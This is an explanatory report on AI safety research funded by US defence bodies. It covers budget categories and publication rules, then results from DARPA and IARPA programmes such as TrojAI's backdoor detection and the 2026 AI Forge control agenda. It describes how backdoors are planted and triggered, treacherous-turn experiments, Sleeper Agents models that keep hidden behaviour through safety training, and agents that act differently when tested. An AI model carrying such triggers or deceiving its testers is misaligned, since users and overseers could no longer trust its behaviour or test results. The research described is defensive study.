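# Fundamental AI safety research in military and defence research establishments

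## What counts as fundamental AI safety research in a defence setting?

AI safety research is research on preventing artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing serious unintended harm, including harm from systems more capable than today's. It includes work on alignment (making a system pursue the goals its developers or users intend), interpretability (explaining a system's behaviour, often by studying its internal workings) and adversarial robustness (keeping a system working correctly when someone tries to manipulate it). Universities and AI companies carry out much of this work. Armed forces also pay for some of it through defence research establishments, which are the agencies, laboratories and firms that fund or carry out research for them.

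Militaries have funded AI since the field began. *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, 2024) calls the US Department of Defense "arguably the first major investor" in it. The department (also called the Department of War since September 2025) requested $1.8 billion for AI research, development, testing and evaluation in its 2024 budget. That total does not separate work on building better target recognisers from work on why they fail. Identifying the safety research within it requires knowing who does the work, how close it is to a finished weapon, what problem it addresses and who may read the results.

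### Who pays and who does the work

Some defence bodies only hand out money. The best known is DARPA, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which has no laboratories of its own and pays outside teams. (Its AI Forge programme, for example, is for university-led projects on interpretability, adversarial robustness and AI control. Among safety researchers, AI control usually means keeping AI systems from doing harm even if they do not share human intent.)

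Government laboratories, such as the US Naval Research Laboratory in Washington, do research mostly with federal employees. Defence companies such as Lockheed Martin do research under contract and also fund some of their own in the hope of selling the product. Contractor-run laboratories fall somewhere between the two. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology runs Lincoln Laboratory for the Department of Defense under a long-term agreement, and the staff work for the institute rather than the government.

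Universities do much of the work, although they are not defence bodies. In defence contracting, a university, company or laboratory that carries out research under a contract or grant is called a "performer". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), universities received $1.6 billion of the US Department of Defense's $2.8 billion basic research budget in fiscal year 2021, more than half. Widder and colleagues report that Carnegie Mellon University gets 42% of its research funding from the department.

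The kind of organisation doing the research affects how much of it becomes public. A professor with a DARPA grant usually wants to publish, since academic careers depend on it. A company may have commercial reasons to withhold the same finding, even if it isn't militarily sensitive.

### From basic research to prototype

The Department of Defense sorts its research budget by how close the work is to a finished product. Categories 6.1 (basic research), 6.2 (applied research) and 6.3 (advanced technology development) make up its "science and technology" budget. The Congressional Research Service counted $22.4 billion in these three categories in fiscal year 2023, or 16% of the department's main research and development appropriation. Most of the rest pays for developing, testing and upgrading particular systems.

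The National Academies' *Budget Activity Definitions* reproduces the official definitions. Basic research aims to gain knowledge "without specific applications towards processes or products in mind", but in fields related to long-term national security needs. Applied research aims to find ways to meet a recognised need, but does not include developing a system. In advanced technology development, engineers build components into prototypes and test them in the field or in simulation.

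A hypothetical case shows the difference. Suppose the question is why an image-recognition model fails in conditions unlike those it trained on.

- **6.1:** Researchers look for something measurable that predicts the failure. They might test whether a model's error rate rises with the distance between a new image and the training images, as the model represents them internally. If it does, they try to prove a limit on how large the rise can be.
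- **6.2:** A second team starts from a general military need, such as recognising vehicles from the air in any season. It writes software that measures that distance for each incoming image and warns the operator when the image is too unfamiliar. The team then counts how many errors the warning catches and how many false alarms it raises.
- **6.3:** Engineers install the software in the camera system of a prototype drone and fly it over a test range, to find out whether operators get the warning early enough to act on it.

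The 6.1 result, if it holds, applies to hospital scanners as much as to drones, while the 6.3 result is mostly about one camera system.

Widder and colleagues read Department of Defense funding calls from 2007 to 2023 and argue that the line between basic and applied work is much less firm than researchers like to think. In the 2024 call for the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship, a basic research award, the department requests "blue sky" research and also lists "future revolutionary new capabilities for DoD" among its aims. The Navy invites basic and applied proposals in a single call, with little to tell them apart. Funding calls are evidence of what an agency hopes to buy, and the resulting research may differ. Still, although a 6.1 code is a guide to how far the work is from a product, it does not show that the sponsor had no military use in mind, let alone that the work concerns safety.

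### Safety, assurance, security and the law

The budget codes have no category for safety, and defence officials often use other words for it. The main current US policy on military and intelligence uses of AI, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), defines reliability, robustness, steerability, controllability and AI security, but not AI safety. The closest term is steerability, the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues a given set of objectives, which is nearly the definition of alignment. The memorandum also directs agencies to prioritise research on reliability, robustness, steerability and controllability, but "in fulfillment of mission requirements". This could include anything from a general theory of how AI systems come to have goals to a better off-switch for one drone.

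Assurance is evidence and argument that a particular system is fit for a particular use. An assurance team asks whether the recogniser on a given aircraft meets its required error rate, while a safety researcher asks why recognisers of that type fail and whether the failure will get worse as systems become more capable. The assurance team can do its job without a theory of the failure if it tests enough and the conditions of use resemble the test conditions. The White House uses "assurance" more broadly, to include contract terms that stop a supplier from disabling an AI system that troops depend on. Those terms address a concern about supply, and some safety researchers might prefer that the supplier keep the ability to disable the system.

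The same memorandum defines AI security as protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI systems. Security staff try to stop people from stealing a model, corrupting its training data or knocking it offline. This work assumes an adversary, but many of the failures that worry safety researchers can happen without one.

Rules on the lawful use of weapons are also different, because they bind people and don't explain why a recogniser misreads a scene. The department issued its policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), last updated it in January 2023. The White House memorandum set a deadline of early September 2026 for another update. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reports that the 2023 version requires commanders and operators to use such weapons with appropriate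 care and in accordance with the law of war, treaties, weapon safety rules and rules of engagement.

All four concerns apply to what the directive calls an unintended engagement, in which force hits people or objects that the operators did not mean to target. The Federation of American Scientists quotes the 2012 version's list of possible causes, which includes both "jamming, spoofing, decoys" and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". A drone's recogniser might, for example, label a snow-covered bus as an armoured vehicle. The error is a safety problem if snow alone caused it, and a security problem if an enemy painted a pattern on the roof to provoke it. Assurance covers whether testers should have caught the weakness, and law covers whether the commander took appropriate care. A model that detects images unlike its training data might help against both snow and painted patterns.

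### Three tests

Since official labels do not settle which defence projects count as fundamental AI safety research, it helps to put three questions to each project.

Work passes the capability test if it is about systems more capable than today's. The snow project probably fails, even as 6.1 research, if the team studies only current image classifiers. It would do better if the team also studied whether the failure shrinks or grows as models become more capable. This test is the hardest to apply because researchers can learn about future systems by experimenting on small present ones, and a proposal can mention future systems without the project ever studying them.

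Work passes the generality test if its results would hold beyond one weapon or mission. The budget codes help somewhat, since 6.1 work tends to pass and 6.3 work tends not to. But generality is a matter of degree, and a prototype trial can reveal a failure that nobody had predicted and that proves to be common.

Work passes the openness test if outsiders can read it and check it. Checking is harder than reading, because other researchers need the model and the data, or enough detail to rebuild them. A paper may be public, for example, while the aerial images used in its experiments are not.

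A project can pass some of these tests and fail others. For example, a secret study of how advanced models come to deceive their operators would pass on capability and generality but fail on openness. The work might be excellent, but outsiders would be unable to tell whether it was.

### What outsiders may read

A university team can do unclassified research on a 6.1 (basic research) defence grant, working without security clearances and publishing everything it finds. US policy has favoured this arrangement for four decades.

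The policy dates from the Cold War. In 1982 the Department of Defense and the National Science Foundation sponsored a National Academy of Sciences study, led by Dale Corson of Cornell University, of whether the government needed to control scientific information. It concluded that a good deal of US technology had reached the Soviet Union, but little of it through universities and open scientific communication. In 1985 the Reagan administration issued National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*. The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results "ordinarily are published and shared broadly within the scientific community". If national security requires control over federally funded fundamental research, the funding agency must classify it, and must decide whether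 to do so before awarding the money. Otherwise the agency may not restrict the research, except as statutes provide.

That exception leaves room for export-control law, among other things. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned at the time that a careful reading of the directive and its cover memorandum revealed a loophole.

The definition is also a little circular, because research is fundamental if scientists ordinarily publish it, and they may publish it because it is fundamental. An official has to decide in advance whether work is fundamental. Under the Department of Defense's *Contracted Fundamental Research Memo* (2008), a call for proposals should indicate whether the department expects the work to be fundamental, and any limits on publication must appear in the contract or grant. Under Secretary Ashton Carter issued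 similar guidance in 2010, for reasons that the Federation of American Scientists could not identify.

The department then uses a lettered distribution statement to control who receives a technical document. The current letters come from the Department of Defense's *Distribution Statements on DoD Technical Information* (2023).

| Statement | Who may receive the document |
|---|---|
| A | Anyone |
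| B | US government agencies |
| C | US government agencies and their contractors |
| D | The Department of Defense and its US contractors |
| E | The Department of Defense only |
| F | Only those whom the controlling office approves |

Contracted fundamental research is normally marked Distribution Statement A, which allows public release, except in rare cases where publication would be likely to reveal how military systems perform or manufacturing technologies that are unique and critical to defence. A document that reaches the department's technical library without a statement is automatically assigned Statement E, so a report can be withheld from the public because someone forgot to mark it.

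Documents with letters B to F need not be classified. Many contain controlled unclassified information (CUI), which people can read without a security clearance but may not freely publish. One category of CUI covers technical information with a military or space application but excludes general scientific principles of the kind universities teach. It would presumably cover the error rates of a particular drone camera but not a theorem about unfamiliar images. The boundary is less clear in real projects. NSDD-189 provides for control through classification and has no middle category, and the National Academies conclude that CUI "has blurred the lines for fundamental research".

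Pre-publication review follows the same division. The Department of Defense reviews its own information before release but exempts the results of unclassified fundamental research, unless a statute, regulation or executive order requires otherwise. The professor with the 6.1 grant can therefore normally send a paper to a conference without the clearance that the engineer on the 6.3 prototype has to wait for.

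Research with open results may still have limits on who can take part. In January 2026 the department barred fundamental research awards to firms on its list of Chinese military companies and ordered more spot checks, according to the Department of War's *The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW‑Funded Research*. Under its revised criteria for reviewing proposals, certain international collaborations and co-authorships can affect eligibility for funding, according to Michigan State University's summary, *Department of Defense (Department of War) Updated Risk Matrix for Fundamental Research*. A scientist abroad may therefore be free to read and check a paper but be a risky choice of co-author.

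Classification is the strictest control because only people with a clearance and a need to know may see the results. It is also error-prone. Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, cites an Air Force notice describing high error rates and frequent over-classification. Classification is therefore weak evidence that an AI safety study contains anything dangerous. Outsiders also cannot work out from the budget how much classified AI safety research exists. The Congressional Research Service's breakdown of research spending by type of work puts the money for classified research, whatever its subject, under 6.7, the code for upgrading systems already in service.

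## What have US defence-funded AI safety programmes found so far?

Outsiders cannot tell what classified AI safety research has found, but several open programmes have produced results. In *Advancing the Research and Development of Assured Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a defence and intelligence working group judged that DARPA and the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) were leading the way within government. Like DARPA, IARPA pays outside teams, but it belongs to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

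Four of the programmes have ended: DARPA's Explainable AI, Assured Autonomy and GARD, and IARPA's TrojAI. TrojAI's methods and failures are by far the most fully documented. All four started before chatbots based on large language models became common, and only TrojAI lasted long enough to test such models in any depth.

### Explaining a decision to the person who relies on it

DARPA devised its Explainable AI programme (XAI) in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021. Deep neural networks, which are behind most recent progress in AI, give answers without explaining them. DARPA wanted users to "better understand, trust, and effectively manage" such systems, in the words of Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021), two of whom worked at the agency. It expected models that perform better to be harder to explain, so it funded both methods for explaining high-performing networks and improvements to models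 that are easier to explain.

In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha list the psychology of explanation among the programme's challenges, because an explanation is no use if the user misunderstands it. A literature review for the programme, *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), has a chapter on testing explanations with human participants.

Rutgers University and GE Healthcare ran one such test with radiologists. The AI system looked for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung, common among battlefield injuries) and explained each decision by showing similar images it had learned from. According to DARPA slides hosted by the National Academies, the radiologists could predict the algorithm's answer better than they could predict the condition itself. This is a good result for the explanations, because a user who can predict the system's answers has some chance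 of predicting its mistakes, but it doesn't show that the radiologists made better diagnoses.

Other teams were less encouraged. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) reviews one team's work in the programme on reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error from a reward signal. Many agents that seemed to perform well turned out to be extremely brittle, and the team could not usefully explain them. The human subjects also formed "fantastically wrong mental models" of the AI systems and often kept them despite the explanations, so even an accurate explanation can leave a user with a false picture of the system.

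*Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (2020) describes the XAI programme as largely focused on local explanations, which give the reasons for one decision after the model has made it. These may be enough for a radiologist, but they reveal little about the model's future decisions, which matter to someone worried that it has learned dangerous behaviour. Some XAI researchers looked inside the models, and one team drew a causal graph of the activity within an image-recognition network. Interpretability researchers have since done much more of this work.

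### Proof, confidence and deceptive inputs

DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme examined how to justify trust in vehicles and aircraft with learned components. *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes a two-part approach. At design time, engineers use formal methods to prove mathematically that a design meets a written specification. Once the system is running, a monitor checks for behaviour outside the limits that the proof assumed.

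The second part is necessary because nobody can write a full specification for a component such as a recogniser. Engineers can prove that an aircraft will brake if its software reports an obstacle, but they have no formal definition of what an obstacle looks like. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023), which acknowledges an Assured Autonomy contract, offers a partial remedy. It uses Gaussian process regression, a statistical method that gives each prediction a margin of error, which widens for inputs unlike the data it was fitted to. Engineers can use this margin in an assurance case (a structured argument that a system is safe) and update the case while the system operates.

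Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, applied a similar measure to a real autonomous aviation system, where it could help decide when to take precautions during operation. This is useful engineering, but the confidence figure is only as good as its statistical assumptions. The method also only assesses whether a component is accurate enough for a given job, so it doesn't show what the component has learned to aim for.

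GARD stands for Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception. "Deception" here means adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered, often very slightly, to cause a model to make a mistake. Researchers had proposed many defences, but it was hard to know which ones worked, because a defence can stop the attacks its inventors tried and still fail against others. *What Clinical Trials Can Teach Us* (2021) describes GARD as an attempt to build a common platform for evaluating attacks and defences, and compares the need for such a platform with the need for trials in medicine.

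*Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) lists the outputs of DARPA's Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) programme: a virtual testbed, a toolbox and a benchmark dataset. These help researchers test whether a defence works, but they don't guarantee robustness. They may still have been the right things to build first. *Algorithmic Robustness* (2023) groups GARD with two other DARPA programmes on unreliable AI, one on systems that can assess the limits of their own competence and one on coping with novelty in the open world.

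### How TrojAI built its test

A backdoor, or trojan, is behaviour that someone has hidden in a model and that appears only when a particular trigger is present. *Trojan Detection Evaluation*, by Majurski, Juba and colleagues, gives the example of a traffic-sign classifier. An attacker adds a few pictures of stop signs with yellow squares on them to the training data, each labelled "speed limit sign". The finished model classifies ordinary stop signs correctly, so it passes its tests, but anyone can make it misclassify a stop sign by putting a yellow sticker on it. IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* gives a military example, in which a classifier that separates soldiers from civilians classifies anyone with a military patch as a civilian.

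IARPA announced TrojAI in 2019, started it in 2020 and extended it in 2022. The main source is *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), which the programme's managers, research teams and evaluators wrote together. TrojAI was an intelligence programme, but the Department of Defense supported some of the evaluation through a federally funded laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University.

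Evaluators led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested whether a buyer who receives a finished model, without its training data, can tell if it contains a backdoor. They needed many models whose status they knew, so they trained 19,264, about half with backdoors. The smallest had a few layers and the largest had 9 billion parameters (the numbers, or weights, that a model learns).

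The early models classified traffic signs. For each training image, the evaluators pasted a sign on to a street scene. In some images they added a coloured polygon as a trigger and changed the label. They also put the polygon on other types of sign and left those labels correct, so that the model would learn to respond only to a particular polygon on a particular type of sign. Some triggers worked only in one position or one colour. Others were filters over the whole image, such as a sepia tint, which are harder to find because there is no patch to look for.

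Later rounds covered object detection, text, malware detection and reinforcement learning. In one grid game, an agent normally earns a reward for reaching a green square, and the reward shrinks the longer it takes. The evaluators changed the reward so that an agent that had seen five lava squares in the shape of a cross earned its reward by walking into that lava instead. The trained agent played normally until it saw the cross.

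Research teams received some of the models for practice, then submitted detection software. NIST ran the software on models the teams had not seen, using machines without internet access, and posted the results on a public leaderboard. Outside researchers could also enter, but fewer did than the organisers had hoped.

A detector gives each model a probability, p, that it has a backdoor. At first the main score was cross-entropy, which for a single model is −ln(p) if there is a backdoor and −ln(1 − p) if there is not. Lower is better, and a detector that always outputs 0.5 scores 0.69. A detector that gives a clean model a probability of 0.9 scores 2.3 on it, and one that gives it 1.0 gets an infinite score. The teams soon learned to avoid extreme probabilities, and spent a good deal of effort adjusting their probabilities when they might have been improving detection.

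The evaluators therefore switched to ROC-AUC (AUC from here on), the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

### How accurate the detectors were

Two methods dominated. In weight analysis, a team computes statistics on a model's weights and trains a second model to recognise traces of a backdoor in them. This is fast and needs no input data, but it requires a set of clean and backdoored models to learn from. In trigger inversion, software searches for a small change to the input that reliably flips the model's answer. Finding one suggests a backdoor, and the change itself provides some evidence because it can resemble the actual trigger. The search is slow. For one object-detection round, existing scanners needed about 50 hours per model, and the time limit was ten minutes.

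The best trigger-inversion detectors reached AUCs between 0.91 and 0.93 in the four image-classification rounds of 2020 and early 2021, and between 0.92 and 0.95 in the text rounds of 2021 and early 2022. In several later rounds, trigger inversion can be compared with one team's weight statistics.

| Round | Best AUC, trigger inversion | AUC, weight statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
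| Grid game with fixed lava layout, July 2023 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Grid game with random lava, August 2023 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Android malware detection, November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Network traffic classification, February 2024 | 0.71 | 0.72 |

These are strong results for a problem on which there was little research in 2019. They are less reassuring for someone buying a model, because half of the test models had backdoors and presumably very few real ones do. If 10 models in 10,000 had backdoors, a detector with an AUC of 0.92 might catch eight of them while falsely flagging one in eight clean models, which is more than 1,200 false alarms.

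False alarms were a persistent problem for TrojAI. Some occurred because clean models also learn shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, which an attacker can exploit much like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call these weaknesses "natural" trojans. They matter for AI safety because they arise without anyone planting them, and methods for detecting sabotage can sometimes find them.

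### How well detection carried over

A buyer will not know which trigger, training method or model type an attacker chose, so a detector has to work on models unlike those used to develop it. The evaluators tested this by running the detectors from each of three rounds, all on image classification, on the models from the other two.

Most detectors did badly on models from rounds other than the one they were built for. One team's third-round software did well on third-round models but poorly on those from the second and fourth rounds. Another team did well on fourth-round models but not on earlier ones. A third team improved with experience, and its fourth-round entries also did well on second-round models and passably on third-round ones. Reese and colleagues count this as a success, which seems fair, although it is one team and one type of task. Every team had to do substantial new work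 to move from images to text.

The evidence on whether detectors work on new architectures (neural network designs) is mixed. In a separate analysis, many detectors still worked when the architecture and source data changed, but were extremely sensitive to other factors, such as the learning rate used in training, the model's accuracy and the characteristics of the trigger. According to the chapter on weight analysis, however, a method that works on one architecture may need significant adaptation for another.

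Weight analysis is difficult partly because the order of the units within a layer of a neural network is arbitrary. Two networks can compute exactly the same function with their weights in different places, and a detector that compares weights position by position will then compare the wrong ones. One team sorted the weights before comparing them. On small digit-recognition networks trained from different random starting points, sorting raised the AUC from 0.54, barely better than chance, to 0.87. On traffic-sign models that used a newer design, the vision transformer, it raised the AUC from 0.44 to 0.90.

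However, sorting the weights made detection worse for models that all descended from one known original. Their weights were already in matching positions, so the detector could subtract the original's weights and inspect the differences. A buyer who knows which original a model descends from therefore has an advantage.

Weight analysis also became less accurate as models grew in one comparison that held the task and trigger fixed, perhaps because a larger network has more spare capacity and can spread a backdoor more thinly. The comparison is confounded, though, because larger models also yield more statistics, so the analysis needs more examples to learn from.

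### Language models

Four teams scored a perfect 1.00 in the first language-model round, in April 2024, but the test was small and the backdoors in it were crude. The scores therefore don't contradict the statement in the same final report's executive summary that large language models make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible".

The round had only twelve test models, and each backdoor linked a fixed phrase to a fixed response. One trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer". Those words appeared together so often in training that the model, given "mercury", would complete the phrase. Detectors could exploit this over-learning. The most successful, BAIT, searched for the planted response rather than the trigger. It tried each word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary as the possible start of that response and checked whether the model continued with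 unusually high confidence. Across 125 language models, most of which the BAIT team had trained itself, BAIT averaged an AUC of 0.98, against 0.61 for older methods.

Weaker backdoors were another matter. The evaluators took twelve models that had missed the official round's standard, including ones whose triggers worked less than 95% of the time, and ran the four perfect detectors on them. The results varied widely, and the worst fell to about the level of guessing. An attacker might be quite content with a backdoor that works half the time, if enough people use the model. (The same experiment on an earlier question-answering round gave a much smaller drop, with a median below 0.05.)

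The evaluators then built subtler backdoors. In one, the model answers the user's question correctly and then moves into an advertisement for a related fictional product. Because the model invented advertisements that were not in its training data, there is no fixed response for a method like BAIT to reconstruct. Other researchers have used a whole subject, such as computer science, as the trigger.

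TrojAI's evaluators also tried to find backdoors with two interpretability tools that safety researchers use widely. The first, a linear probe, is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Probes detected when a backdoor was active with an average AUC of 0.94 at the best layer, and the signal was usually present by the fourth of 32 layers. But the evaluators had to know the trigger to train the probe, so this result shows that the information is inside the model, not that a buyer could find it. The second, a sparse autoencoder, breaks the activity into many features without anyone specifying what to look for, which is closer to what a buyer needs. The evaluators found no feature they could attribute to the backdoor.

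### Removing a backdoor

A large model is expensive, and its owner may prefer to repair it than to throw it away. TrojAI's later rounds tested this with a score called fidelity:

fidelity = (share of the attack's success removed) × (share of normal performance kept)

If a repair cuts the attack's success rate from 100% to 10% and the model's accuracy from 90% to 81%, it removes 90% of the attack's success and keeps 90% of the accuracy, so fidelity is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Because the two factors are multiplied, a team can't win by wrecking the model, which would disable the backdoor but also destroy the accuracy.

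On image classifiers, one method reached a fidelity of 0.97 by correcting the model's internal activity as each image came in, without changing its weights. On language models, the best score in one snapshot of the leaderboard was 0.52, and NIST's example software, provided mainly to show teams how to submit an entry, scored 0.45. After the best repair, the attacks still succeeded about two times in three. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved scientific problem and say a defender cannot be certain that a repaired model is clean.

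### Newer programmes

DARPA's recent programmes return to many of the same questions. CLARA is the most clearly fundamental of them. It combines machine learning, which handles messy data but is hard to check, with automated reasoning, the older branch of AI in which software derives conclusions from explicit rules. Automated reasoning is easy to check but struggles with large problems. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program* describes a call for basic and applied research, with up to $2 million for each project over two phases totalling 24 months. Teams must produce theory and open-source software, and show that a user can follow the system's logic. Example applications include planning courses of action and treating patients with several conditions.

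Proposals were due on 17 April 2026, and DARPA aimed to complete the awards within 120 days of its announcement. On that timetable, the first teams would have had only a few months to work by December 2026, which is too little time to produce results.

DARPA has launched other relevant programmes since 2024. Through AIQ (Artificial Intelligence Quantified), it is looking for mathematical guarantees about what an AI system can and cannot do. SABER funds a "red team" that attacks AI systems meant for the battlefield to find their weaknesses. ASIMOV is about measuring how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready an autonomous system is to operate in it. AI Forge, which began in 2026, is closer to the concerns of AI safety researchers.

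The table shows the results of the tests for capability (whether the work is about systems more capable than today's), generality and openness. The judgements for CLARA, AIQ, SABER and ASIMOV are based on their stated aims.

| Programme | Capability | Generality | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|
| XAI | No | Mostly, though explanations needed tailoring to each use | Mostly |
| Assured Autonomy | No | Methods yes, individual safety cases no | At least in part |
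| GARD | No | Yes | Yes, through shared tools and data |
| TrojAI | Slightly | In part, since detectors transferred poorly | Yes, including models and a public leaderboard |
| CLARA | Not directly | Yes | Probably, given the open-source requirement |
| AIQ | Possibly, if its guarantees extend to stronger systems | Yes | Too early to say |
| SABER | No | Limited by its focus on battlefield systems | Too early to say |
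| ASIMOV | Partly, as it looks ahead to future autonomy | Limited by its military setting | Too early to say |

### Goals that nobody intended

The capability column is the weakest, and its largest gap is on whether a system might come to pursue goals that its makers did not intend, a question central to alignment. Backdoors are a different problem because somebody chose their trigger and effect, and detectors look for traces of that choice.

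Some early defence-funded work addressed how to give a machine acceptable goals. In 2014 the Office of Naval Research, which funds science for the US Navy, gave a group of universities $7.5 million over five years to study moral reasoning in robots. In 2016 Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison of the Georgia Institute of Technology, with support from the same office and from DARPA, proposed that an AI agent could learn values from stories. In their example, a robot has to fetch a prescription drug as quickly as possible, and the quickest way is to steal it. In stories about pharmacy visits, people usually wait in line and pay, and the agent earns a reward for following the same sequence. The idea is clever, but it teaches convention more than morality, and an agent that follows the story for the reward might behave differently once the reward stops.

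In a side experiment more closely related to alignment, TrojAI's evaluators studied what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a treacherous turn, in which an AI system behaves well while people can switch it off and pursues its own aims once they cannot. They built simple reinforcement learning environments, with a signal or a second agent standing in for the human observer, and set the rewards to favour a treacherous turn. The agents never developed this behaviour on their own, but the team could easily produce something similar by poisoning the training or having the agent imitate examples.

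The negative result offers little reassurance, because the environments were simple and the agents had nothing like a language model's knowledge of people or of its own situation. An agent can also miss a rewarding strategy simply because it never happened to try it in training, which isn't evidence about its motives.

Research on the planted version has continued for longer. Reese and colleagues discuss *Sleeper Agents*, a study led by the AI company Anthropic, in which researchers trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training. Training against examples of the bad behaviour sometimes taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely, which hid the problem instead of removing it. The study did not test how likely a model is to acquire a hidden aim without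 being deliberately trained to have one. Reese and colleagues list the treacherous turn in reinforcement learning as a subject for future research.

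## What did DARPA begin funding in 2026?

In 2026 DARPA started two efforts that come closer than its earlier programmes to studying whether an AI system might pursue goals nobody gave it. Through AI Forge, it plans to pay university teams to do research using models and computing power from leading AI companies. Through AICRAFT, a much smaller project, it pays for engineers to test alignment researchers' ideas for two weeks at a time.

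### How AI Forge began

In *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, the White House told DARPA to launch a "technology development program" on interpretability, AI control systems and adversarial robustness. DARPA was to work with the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department centre that tests advanced AI models. The instruction is one sentence long and does not specify the research questions.

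DARPA settled those questions largely at a workshop in January 2026. The resulting research agenda, DARPA's *AI Forge*, lists among the participants eight frontier AI companies (those that build the most advanced models) and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies. *Frontier AI for National Security* (Marge, 2026), by programme manager Matthew Marge, also lists NSF and NIST, CAISI's parent institute. Neither account mentions the universities, which will do the research.

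AI Forge launched publicly on 1 June 2026. DARPA's announcement, *AI Forge* (2026), gives the programme's hypothesis that "pre-competitive" research (work that rival companies can share because it is not yet a product) can speed up the adoption of AI by industry and federal agencies. In NSF's version of the announcement, Erwin Gianchandani, one of the agency's assistant directors, predicts that AI Forge will "propel advancements in AI capabilities". By these standards, the programme could succeed by getting agencies to use AI sooner, even if it did little about the risks from more advanced systems.

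DARPA justifies the spending by arguing that companies neglect problems with no immediate commercial payoff. This is only partly convincing, because AI companies already study interpretability and hidden behaviour, as Anthropic did in *Sleeper Agents*. The argument is stronger for problems that few commercial customers have, such as stopping an AI system from carrying data between classification levels.

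### Fifteen challenges

The agenda has three parts, which DARPA calls thrusts, with five challenges in each. Several challenges concern agents, AI systems that plan and act over many steps, often by using other software. The table paraphrases the main question in each challenge.

| Thrust | Question |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | Which internal mechanisms cause a model's decisions, and can operators use them to predict what it will do? |
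| Interpretability | When a system fails after a long series of steps, what went wrong, if nobody can look inside the model? |
| Interpretability | Can software explain models automatically without producing fluent but false explanations? |
| Interpretability | Why did an agent take one sequence of actions and not another? |
| Interpretability | How can people check scientific work by AI systems that surpass human experts? |
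| AI control | Can a model recognise its own uncertainty, and defer to people when goals or conditions change? |
| AI control | What exactly is running, which parts did an AI system write, and what has changed since the last version? |
| AI control | Can an agent's actions stay within set limits even if the agent is not trustworthy? |
| AI control | Can operators correct an agent while it works, without disrupting the mission? |
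| AI control | Do test results predict how an agent will behave in real use, even if it can recognise a test? |
| Adversarial robustness | Can a model stay reliable if someone has corrupted part of its training data? |
| Adversarial robustness | Can defences keep up with an attacker, perhaps another AI system, that learns from each attempt? |
| Adversarial robustness | Can a group of agents keep cooperating after an attacker has taken over some of them? |
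| Adversarial robustness | Can a system keep learning in use without an attacker teaching it the wrong things? |
| Adversarial robustness | Which measurements of robustness are good enough to support a decision to deploy? |

The challenge on corrupted training data continues TrojAI's work on backdoors, but DARPA now assumes that nobody can check all the data used to train a large model, so it aims to limit the damage that corrupted data can do.

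The control thrust is a bigger departure from earlier work. DARPA says an agent might be untrustworthy because its learned goals may diverge from what its operator intends, or because unexpected behaviour may emerge during long tasks. It also wants tests that look for deception and for goals that drift over time. Of the four completed programmes, only TrojAI touched on such questions, and only in side experiments. The control thrust is close to what safety researchers usually mean by AI control.

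The agenda rests on some military assumptions. On systems that learn while in use, DARPA holds that "the operational benefits of continual learning outweigh the risks". A team funded under that challenge would take continual learning as given and study how to make it secure. Some safety researchers would first want to debate whether to allow it, because a model that keeps learning may soon differ from the one that testers approved.

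### Finding causes inside a model

Many interpretability methods find only correlations. Suppose a vehicle recogniser contains an internal unit that is active in 95% of the images it labels "armoured vehicle" and in 5% of the rest. The unit's activity is correlated with the label but may not cause it. To find out, a researcher can switch the unit off, leave the rest of the model unchanged and run the same images again. If many of the labels change, the unit contributed to them. If they don't, either the unit was a by-product of the decision or another part of the network compensated for its loss, and the researcher needs further experiments to tell which.

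TrojAI's linear probes were limited because a model does not necessarily use a signal that a probe can read. DARPA wants researchers to establish which mechanisms cause a decision, how those mechanisms will behave under stress and how the model's logic shifts during operation. Knowing the cause of a behaviour is supposed to help an operator predict when it will occur.

This would be valuable for alignment. If a model behaved well only because an internal mechanism detected that people were watching, its test results would be excellent but misleading, and a causal explanation might expose the problem. It is uncertain whether the methods can do this for a large model, and DARPA describes the existing work as academic proofs of concept. A mechanism that explains a model's behaviour on one set of inputs may not explain it on another, and the stressful conditions that matter most to a military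 user are likely to be ones that nobody has tried.

DARPA also hopes to use the same tools to extract ideas that no one has had from models trained on scientific data. That could be good science, but its purpose is different from safety.

### Knowing when to ask a person

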